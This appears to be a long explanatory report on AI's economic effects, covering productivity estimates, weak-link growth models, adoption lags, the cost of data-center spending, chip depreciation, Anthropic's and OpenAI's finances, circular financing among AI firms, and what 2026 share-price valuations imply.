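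Haskel and Corrado cite published forecasts for labour productivity that range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise faster than total factor productivity because it also rises when each worker has more equipment. In MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, their own central estimate is as much as 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. The estimates differ because they are based on each region's recent investment in software, data and other intangible assets.

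### New tasks and new ideas

Acemoglu's formula counts savings on tasks that people already do. Past technologies also created new work, such as designing websites. Acemoglu agrees that such tasks matter, but when asked where the new tasks for people will come from, he told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet." Leaving them out may make his estimate too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

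Omitting research could matter more in the long run. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised output while people were adopting it, and then the extra growth stopped. The electric dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question, because only inventions like the dynamo and the microscope raise growth for long.

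After ten years, an extra half point of growth a year adds up to about 5%, less than a one-time productivity gain of 7%. After thirty years, it has added 16% and is still accumulating. A ten-year forecast can therefore miss most of the benefit of automated research even if it is otherwise correct.

Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out automated research. But they point out that an AI system may suggest millions of new materials, and somebody still has to test each one in a laboratory. Much of the evidence for faster AI research comes from a field whose experiments run on computers, so it may not apply to materials or medicine.

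### Weak links

The laboratory test is an example of what Jones calls a weak link. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, however fast the others become. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) describes a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the idea into a model. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. A hospital whose paperwork costs nothing still needs nurses, and no amount of extra paperwork will replace them. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by the factor:

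(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. For work that a person could do remotely with a computer, Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP, which is half of what the economy pays to labour. The formula gives these gains:

| σ | Infinite productivity in software (2% of GDP) | Infinite productivity in cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
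| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, so even perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. With σ at 1 or above, no task is essential, and infinite productivity in any task would make output infinite. The conclusion that AI's effect will be small therefore depends heavily on one number that economists can't observe directly. The formula also leaves out any new machines that the automated workers might invent.

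Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that automates research as well as ordinary production. New ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in American business as a whole, 3.6 points a year. Annual growth rises only from about 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

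In another version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth is then close to 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour. No one should take the model literally at that point, but it does show that the weak-links argument allows very fast growth under some assumptions. Bayesian Investor, replying to a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, gets to 30% mostly by expecting earlier automation.

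Jones and Tonetti's history of automation gives some support to the slower version. They calculate that if American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines it already used had kept improving. Growth has depended on moving machines into new tasks, which takes time. However, the results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks industry automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

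The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may continue to do some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If 5% of the economy always needs people, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold at their value of σ, after which growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slower version of the simulation, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from a decade of ordinary growth which is coming.

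*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of their disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. An optimist who expects AI to handle nearly all tasks soon has little reason to worry about the slowest one. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone break into the financial system long before it raises growth much.

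### How quickly firms can adopt it

Even where AI could do a task cheaply, firms still have to start using it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this will take decades. They distinguish four stages: invention of new methods, such as language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; adoption by individuals and firms; and diffusion, in which use spreads and organizations, laws and habits adapt. Benchmarks measure the first stage, and economic effects appear only after the other three.

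Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Early factories kept the layout of steam and water mills, where one long shaft drove all the machines, so replacing the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of production, which also required different training and management.

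Safety slows adoption further. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could not let them learn from unlimited crashes, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero could safely practise against itself for hours.

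In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old for a fast-moving product, but newer counts of users have the same weakness if they don't include how much people use it.

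The best answer to this argument is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old database, work out an undocumented procedure from thousands of past emails, and teach employees how to use it. It can also operate the same screens and programs as a person, so a firm can introduce it without rebuilding everything first. If the cost of reorganizing work falls as models improve, the forty years that electricity needed are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

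Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment because replacing it requires institutions to agree, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. In law, a tool that helps both sides write longer filings may leave the court no better off. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

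Their reply is persuasive for hospitals, courts and other places where someone has to give permission or accept liability. It is weaker for software, marketing or customer support, where a firm can change its methods without asking anyone. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the related question of whether developers can build general AI in a laboratory at all. If models need experience from real workplaces to improve, slow adoption will hold back capability too.

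The expected date of AI's productivity gains also depends on when the delay is counted from. Aghion and Bunel note that AI research turned to machine learning in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay like electricity's would put the gains in the mid-2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

### From faster coding to finished software

Programming offers an early test because programmers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records of their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took them 19% longer.

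That trial tested the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about today's. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the true effect could have been zero in either group. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so some declined to take part or held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. METR's estimates therefore probably understated the benefit.

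Later studies found much more activity. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues associated AI with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

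Weak links could account for that difference. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work of producing a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and other tasks make up 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the other tasks don't speed up, a release takes about 77% as long as before, so a team can produce 30% more of them. The real causes may differ, and AI may also have encouraged people to write code that nobody needed. Either way, counting pull requests would greatly overstate the gain in output.

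### Adoption, profits and jobs

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Census survey counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI, so it is a better measure of how many firms have started using AI than of how much they use it.

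Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a sign that use has outrun results, but McKinsey asked only whether there was an effect, not how large it was. A company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 5% would give the same answer in both years, and one that passed its savings on to customers might report no effect.

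The job evidence is also mixed. In the August 2026 update of Stanford's "Canaries" study, which uses payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Critics point out that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before AI could do much of this work. Comparing workers within the same firm helps to rule out company-wide troubles, but a firm may still have its own reasons to stop hiring junior programmers. Even if AI caused the gap, fewer jobs for beginners would not show that output per hour had risen.

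### Why data centers raise GDP

AI already has a visible effect on American GDP, mainly through construction and equipment. Estevão (2026) reports in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and concludes that growth would have been markedly weaker without AI. This is evidence that companies are spending a lot on AI, but it doesn't show whether AI makes anyone more productive.

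GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A new data center counts as investment when a company builds it, whether or not customers use it. If an American company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that pays for imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million and GDP rises by $20 million. Asian firms manufacture most of the advanced AI chips, so the subtraction for imports is large.

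Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, show that headline investment figures can overstate AI's contribution to growth. In the first three quarters of 2025, spending on computers and related equipment grew at annualized rates of 104%, 62% and 46%. Information technology accounted for more than all of the growth in American private fixed investment in those quarters, because spending on homes and other buildings fell. But its net contribution to GDP was smaller, because much of the hardware was imported. The category also includes computers and software unrelated to AI, which the national accounts don't separate.

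Building data centers takes labour and capital. If a thousand electricians move from building offices to building data centers and produce the same value per hour, the AI boom has changed what the economy makes without making it more productive. Once a data center opens, output per worker may rise because workers have more computing power, but total factor productivity rises only if output grows by more than the extra equipment and labour would explain. However, companies often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense, although the model may be useful for years. Estevão argues that official figures therefore miss much of the wider benefit.

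Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at the prices and rates of use they observed, services from new AI data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in those centers had. They did not study the effect on customers' productivity because it is too early to measure reliably. A bank that buys $10 million of AI services to do work that used to cost it $10 million adds to the AI industry's sales but is no more productive than before.

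## Whether AI spending can earn its return

Companies that build data centers have to recover the cost of the chips before the chips wear out or become obsolete, and also pay investors a return. The income they need is simple to calculate, but it depends heavily on how long the chips last.

### The break-even sum

In economics, a machine's user cost is the amount it must earn each year to cover its depreciation (the value it loses that year) and the return its investors require. For AI equipment, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses depreciation of 25% and a required return of 15%. A $100 machine must therefore earn $40 in its first year, after electricity, staff and other running costs. It is then worth $75 and must earn $30 in its second year, and so on.

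Wachter and Wachter add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts and estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027 bring the total to $2,452 billion. At 40 cents a year for each dollar spent, the equipment must earn about $980 billion a year on top of running costs. If running costs took 30 cents of every dollar of sales, customers would have to pay about $1.4 trillion a year.

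This calculation treats all the equipment as new. If each year's purchases start losing value the following year, about $1,970 billion of the total will be left at the end of 2027, and it will need to earn about $790 billion in 2028. The capex total also includes warehouses and offices unrelated to AI, but leaves out xAI and the smaller cloud companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, since none of the five has issued formal guidance for that year. It may be too low, since 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that the industry expects the largest companies to spend $1.3 trillion.

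### How long a chip lasts

Wachter and Wachter's 25% corresponds to a useful life of four years. The same calculation for three and six years gives:

| Useful life | Needed in the first year per $100 of equipment | Needed on $2,452 billion, all new | Needed in 2028, allowing for wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $48 | $1,185 billion | $884 billion |
| 4 years | $40 | $981 billion | $786 billion |
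| 6 years | $32 | $776 billion | $670 billion |

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming that their servers would last much longer than the two or three years between generations of chips. He estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A company that spends $60 billion on servers records an expense of $10 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years, or $20 billion a year if it assumes three. The cash spent is the same, but the longer assumed life raises reported profit by $10 billion a year for the first three years. If the servers are worthless after that, the company has to write off the remaining $30 billion.

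Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years because that is how long they last in practice, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

A chip that still works may not be worth running, because a newer one can produce the same answers with less electricity. When computing is scarce, though, customers will pay for even old chips. It was scarce in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The longer chip lives look reasonable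 while the scarcity lasts. If companies build too much capacity, the oldest chips will probably lose their customers first, and Burry's shorter lives could become accurate within a year or two.

Short lives also make delays expensive. If a $100 machine earns nothing in its first year, investors are then owed $115, and the machine has to bring in $46 in its second year instead of $30. Railway owners could wait longer for traffic. Wachter and Wachter note that American track mileage grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916. Railways abandoned about 63% of that peak mileage, but only decades after the boom.

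### What customers pay so far

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $108 billion, less than a tenth of the $1.4 trillion above. Run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, are less reliable. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) had already reported a figure near $70 billion in September. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue works out to only $40 billion a year.

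The data centers have other customers too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned about $110 billion in revenue from their main cloud businesses in the September quarter, by 王's figures, up 39%, 48% and 103% respectively from a year earlier. Together that is about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or nearly $160 billion more over a full year at that rate. Some of the increase is unrelated to AI, and some is money that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing, so adding the whole increase to those two companies' revenue would count some dollars twice. Meta rents out little computing and earns its return mainly through better-targeted advertising, which is harder to separate from its other income.

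Revenue is still far below the level needed to earn a return on the equipment, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third. At that rate, the two companies alone would reach $1.4 trillion a year in less than two years. At 20% a quarter, it would take three and a half years, and much of the equipment would need replacing by then.

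### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus gives the most detailed account so far of what an AI developer earns and spends. The annual accounts in a prospectus are audited, but the figures for later quarters usually have not been fully audited. The table combines figures from The Tribune, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

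| Billions of dollars | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | about 160% | 55% | 58% |
| Operating loss | more than 8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 42 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

Anthropic's net losses are mostly an effect of accounting rules. The company raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As its valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Such changes account for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026. The operating loss excludes them, so it is a better guide to the business.

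On that measure Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it paid for the expensive short-term computing and recorded $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and employees' pay in shares, it reports a profit of $2.5 billion. But pay in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted figure makes the company look more profitable than it is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers the business profitable and notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

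Anthropic's purchase commitments are the greater risk. They total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $447.5 billion due before December 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need to average about $190 billion in revenue a year. Some agreements depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver, so the final bill could be lower. But thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage".

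Its customers have made no comparable promises. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and the prospectus warns that many of the largest could cut or stop their spending. The two largest customers' share was 20% in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a hostile commentary on a draft of the filing. The customer base is broadening. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Customers who were already buying a year ago now spend about nine times as much, which shows strong demand, but growth that fast can't continue for long.

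OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted figure excludes another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Two companies selling similar products can therefore have very different finances, and neither company's results can safely be generalized to the whole industry.

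### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that the five large companies are investing sensibly and ask how productive AI must be to justify their spending. Their working paper, which the NBER published in June 2026 without peer review, divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector, companies add capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover its user cost. Under that rule, the capital they want is proportional to productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, they will want twice as much capital for it.

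The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment losing 25% of its value a year, they owned about $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity then jumps by a factor X. Over the next four years the companies have to replace the first year's wear, expand their equipment from $620 billion to X times as much, and replace three years of wear on the larger amount:

total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X)

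Setting the total to $2,452 billion gives an X of about 2.7. The required return of 15% does not affect this result, because it applies equally before and after the jump. X does depend on how long the equipment lasts, rising to about 3.0 for three years and falling to 2.3 for six. Leaving out 2027, for which the spending is only an estimate, reduces X to about 2.0, which means much of the implied boom depends on money that companies have yet to spend.

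To estimate economic growth, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The larger gains therefore depend on the booms happening and are not evidence that they will. Even the moderate scenario is well above Acemoglu's estimate of 1.1% to 1.6% of extra GDP over a decade.

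The weakest premise is that managers are right about what they are buying. As Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, their method reveals the boom that managers believe has happened, and managers in the late 1990s expected demand for fiber-optic cables that few customers went on to use. Citing the 2.7-fold boom as evidence that the spending is justified is circular, because the calculation assumes that the spending will at least break even.

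Competition could lead to overbuilding even if every manager understands the technology. Suppose five companies each expect to win half of a $1 trillion market. Each builds enough for $500 billion of sales, so together they build for $2.5 trillion. Wachter and Wachter test this possibility by repeating the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. Productivity still has to rise twofold to justify Amazon's spending and sixfold to justify Oracle's. Each company is therefore betting on a large boom, but the calculation doesn't show that the boom would cover the spending of all five.

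Managers can also invest too little, because they fear losses or want to limit supply to keep prices high. In that case the true boom would be larger than 2.7-fold. Some executives publicly predict far more than their spending implies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the future described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would require about three further booms, one more than in their most extreme scenario.

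### Who keeps the gain

Even a real boom may enrich customers more than investors. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average word. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, a million tokens from a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Customers often move to newer and more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly, but a developer can't charge much for last year's level of capability.

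Open-weight models are a major reason AI developers may struggle to earn a return on their spending. The weights are published, so any cloud company can sell access to these models at close to the cost of computing, without paying for the training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its capabilities index. A short lead leaves little time to recover the cost of training. If a model costs $5 billion to develop and stays ahead for six months, it has to earn more than $800 million a month above its running costs to recover that in time. But customers may stay longer because they trust a supplier or have built their software around its model, and for difficult work, a slightly more reliable model may be worth paying for.

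Price pressure has had a modest effect on revenue so far. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue. OpenAI has also cut prices to win business customers.

Optimists reply that cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons similarly observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If the price of a token falls by half, revenue still grows as long as customers use more than twice as many. Amazon's results suggest that something like this is happening. On its Bedrock service, which sells access to AI models, the number of tokens grew almost 17-fold in a year, while spending by 500 large customers grew nearly sevenfold.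 The figures cover different groups of customers, but if they are typical, revenue per token fell by more than half and total revenue still rose steeply. At Anthropic, higher usage added about ten times as much revenue in the third quarter as lower prices took away.

More revenue does not guarantee more profit, because every token costs money to produce. If the price and the cost of a token both fall by half while usage triples, revenue and profit each rise by half. If only the price falls, the developer may lose money on every additional customer. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, mostly because of the expensive short-term computing. Cheap models threaten data center owners less than developers, since open-weight models need computing too. But the owners lose out when there are more data centers than customers need.

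### How the money goes round

The same few companies are often one another's customers, suppliers and investors, an arrangement known as circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agrees to pay a smaller cloud company $10 billion over five years for computing. The cloud company uses that contract to borrow $7 billion from lenders and spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can now report $7 billion of sales, and the cloud company has $10 billion of orders, although nobody outside these three companies has yet paid for any computing. The higher sales may raise Nvidia's share price and make its next investment easier.

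Actual deals follow this pattern, although the amounts match less neatly. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. By September 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that borrows heavily to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owned shares in CoreWeave and had promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion.

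Anthropic has similar ties. It has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip makers AMD and Broadcom bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the November listing. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales agents and rivals. Customers bought 47% of Anthropic's services through the two companies' cloud platforms in 2025, and Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

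A supplier can legitimately invest in its customer, and may know better than a bank whether the customer's plans are sound. The chips it sells are also real. But these deals make sales and order books a poor guide to outside demand. Microsoft's contracted future revenue, which reached $677 billion in September 2026, is weaker support for its data centers than its size suggests. In January, Microsoft had said that about 45% of such contracts came from OpenAI, which can honour them only if its own revenue grows or investors keep supporting it.

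The arrangement also means that losses would come at the same time. If OpenAI's customers spent less than expected and OpenAI stopped paying for computing, the smaller cloud company could default on its loans. The lenders would take over used chips and try to sell or rent them just as demand was falling. Nvidia would lose both sales and part of its investment in OpenAI. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, ran into this problem around 2001, after lending customers money to buy its products.

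The size of this risk depends on how much money comes from outside. Most of Anthropic's $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 seems to have come from businesses that wanted to use its models, and OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT users. Those customers make the funding much less circular than critics sometimes suggest, but they do not yet pay enough to support nearly $900 billion of commitments from Anthropic alone.

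### Who pays until the revenue arrives

For most of the boom, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers with cash from their existing businesses. But in the first nine months of 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle reached $556.9 billion, while their operations generated $542.9 billion in cash. It was the first time since 2011 that their combined capital spending had exceeded their operating cash flow, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

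The strain was greatest in the September quarter. Free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capex, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that this was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed in 2012. Microsoft still had free cash flow of $18.6 billion, partly because outside suppliers delivered data centers late. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of chips that it plans to sell.

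A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the same quarter, because accounting rules spread the cost of its servers over several years. Its free cash flow over twelve months was −$42.4 billion, but it had also been negative in 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). The company expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The rating agency S&P Global expects free cash flow at six of the largest builders to recover only in 2029, when many of the chips they bought in 2025 will be near the end of a four-year life.

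Until then, the builders depend more on outside investors. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's sale. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised only $15 billion at $1.25 trillion in November. The lower valuation was still 47% higher than in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. If OpenAI's cash outflow matches its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter, the new money will last about four months.

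## What share prices say about AI

AI companies increasingly depend on outside investors, and share prices roughly measure how much profit those investors expect. In the autumn of 2026, many AI shares lost a third or more of their value and then partly recovered, while analysts kept raising their earnings forecasts for these companies. Whether the shares became cheap depends mostly on whether those forecasts are right.

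### Reading growth out of a price

An investor can use the present-value formula backwards, starting from the price and solving for the growth that would justify it. If a company pays out all its earnings, next year's payment equals next year's earnings, and the formula becomes:

forward price-to-earnings ratio = 1 / (r − g), so g = r − 1 / ratio

Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio was 25 at the start of 2026, according to Mint. Annual earnings were therefore 4% of the share price, so for an investor who requires a 10% annual return, the price made sense only if earnings grew by 6% a year forever. By late November the ratio had fallen to 9.8. Earnings were then 10.2% of the price, which was enough for the same investor even without growth.

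Other published ratios for Nvidia are higher. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO’s exit deepens sector sell-off* gave about 12 on 12 November, using figures from the data company LSEG. According to NDTV Profit, the Indian brokerage JM Financial put the ratio at about 13 in a note of 27 November. The share price moved a lot in those weeks, and the sources may also have used different earnings forecasts. For comparison, The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) gives a ratio of about 17 for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

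| Shares | Date in 2026 | Forward ratio | Lasting growth implied at r = 10% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | start of year | 25 | 6.0% | Mint |
| Nvidia | 12 November | 12 | 1.7% | The Straits Times |
| Nvidia | 27 November | 13 | 2.3% | NDTV Profit |
| Nvidia | late November | 9.8 | −0.2% | Mint |
| Alphabet | start of year | 28 | 6.4% | Mint |
| Alphabet | late November | 18 | 4.4% | Mint |
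| AMD | end of September | 44 | 7.7% | Mint |
| AMD | late November | 25 | 6.0% | Mint |
| S&P 500 | 1 December | 17 | 4.1% | The Business Times |

All the November figures show that investors were paying less for a dollar of Nvidia's forecast earnings than for a dollar of the average large company's. Yet Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion.

Raising the required return from 10% to 12% adds two percentage points to every growth rate in the table. The calculation also assumes that a company can grow without reinvesting any profit. If Nvidia had to reinvest part of its profit to grow, and earned 20% a year on that money, a ratio of 25 would imply growth of 7.5% instead of 6%. A ratio of 9.8 would still imply roughly no growth.

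### Cheap shares or inflated earnings

A low price-to-earnings ratio can mean that the price is too low or that the earnings forecast is too high. If Nvidia's earnings turn out to be half the forecast, an investor who paid 9.8 times forecast earnings will have paid 19.6 times actual earnings. That price implies lasting growth of about 5%, so the shares would not be as cheap as they seemed.

AMD's figures show how much the forecasts matter. Between the end of September and late November, its share price fell by 31% and its expected earnings for the next twelve months rose by 23%, which cut its ratio of price to expected earnings from 44 to 25. Without the higher forecast, the ratio would have fallen only to about 30.

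Those who call the shares cheap can point to the spending plans of the four largest American cloud companies. JM Financial expected them to raise capital expenditure from about $730 billion in 2026 to $935 billion in 2027. Most of the chip makers' earnings come from such spending. Nvidia beat its own revenue guidance by a record $7.8 billion in its latest quarter. On 1 December BlackRock Investment Institute said it had upgraded American shares because the sell-off had created a buying opportunity.

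The sceptics reply that the spending may not last. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that data center operators had committed to 171 gigawatts of new computing supply, judging by announcements from electricity companies. The forecasts he collected average 83 gigawatts of additional demand by 2030, just under half as much. The comparison is rough, since some of the announced projects may never open, but it shows how earnings could come in at half the forecast if builders cut construction to match what their customers need, even if they still believed in AI.

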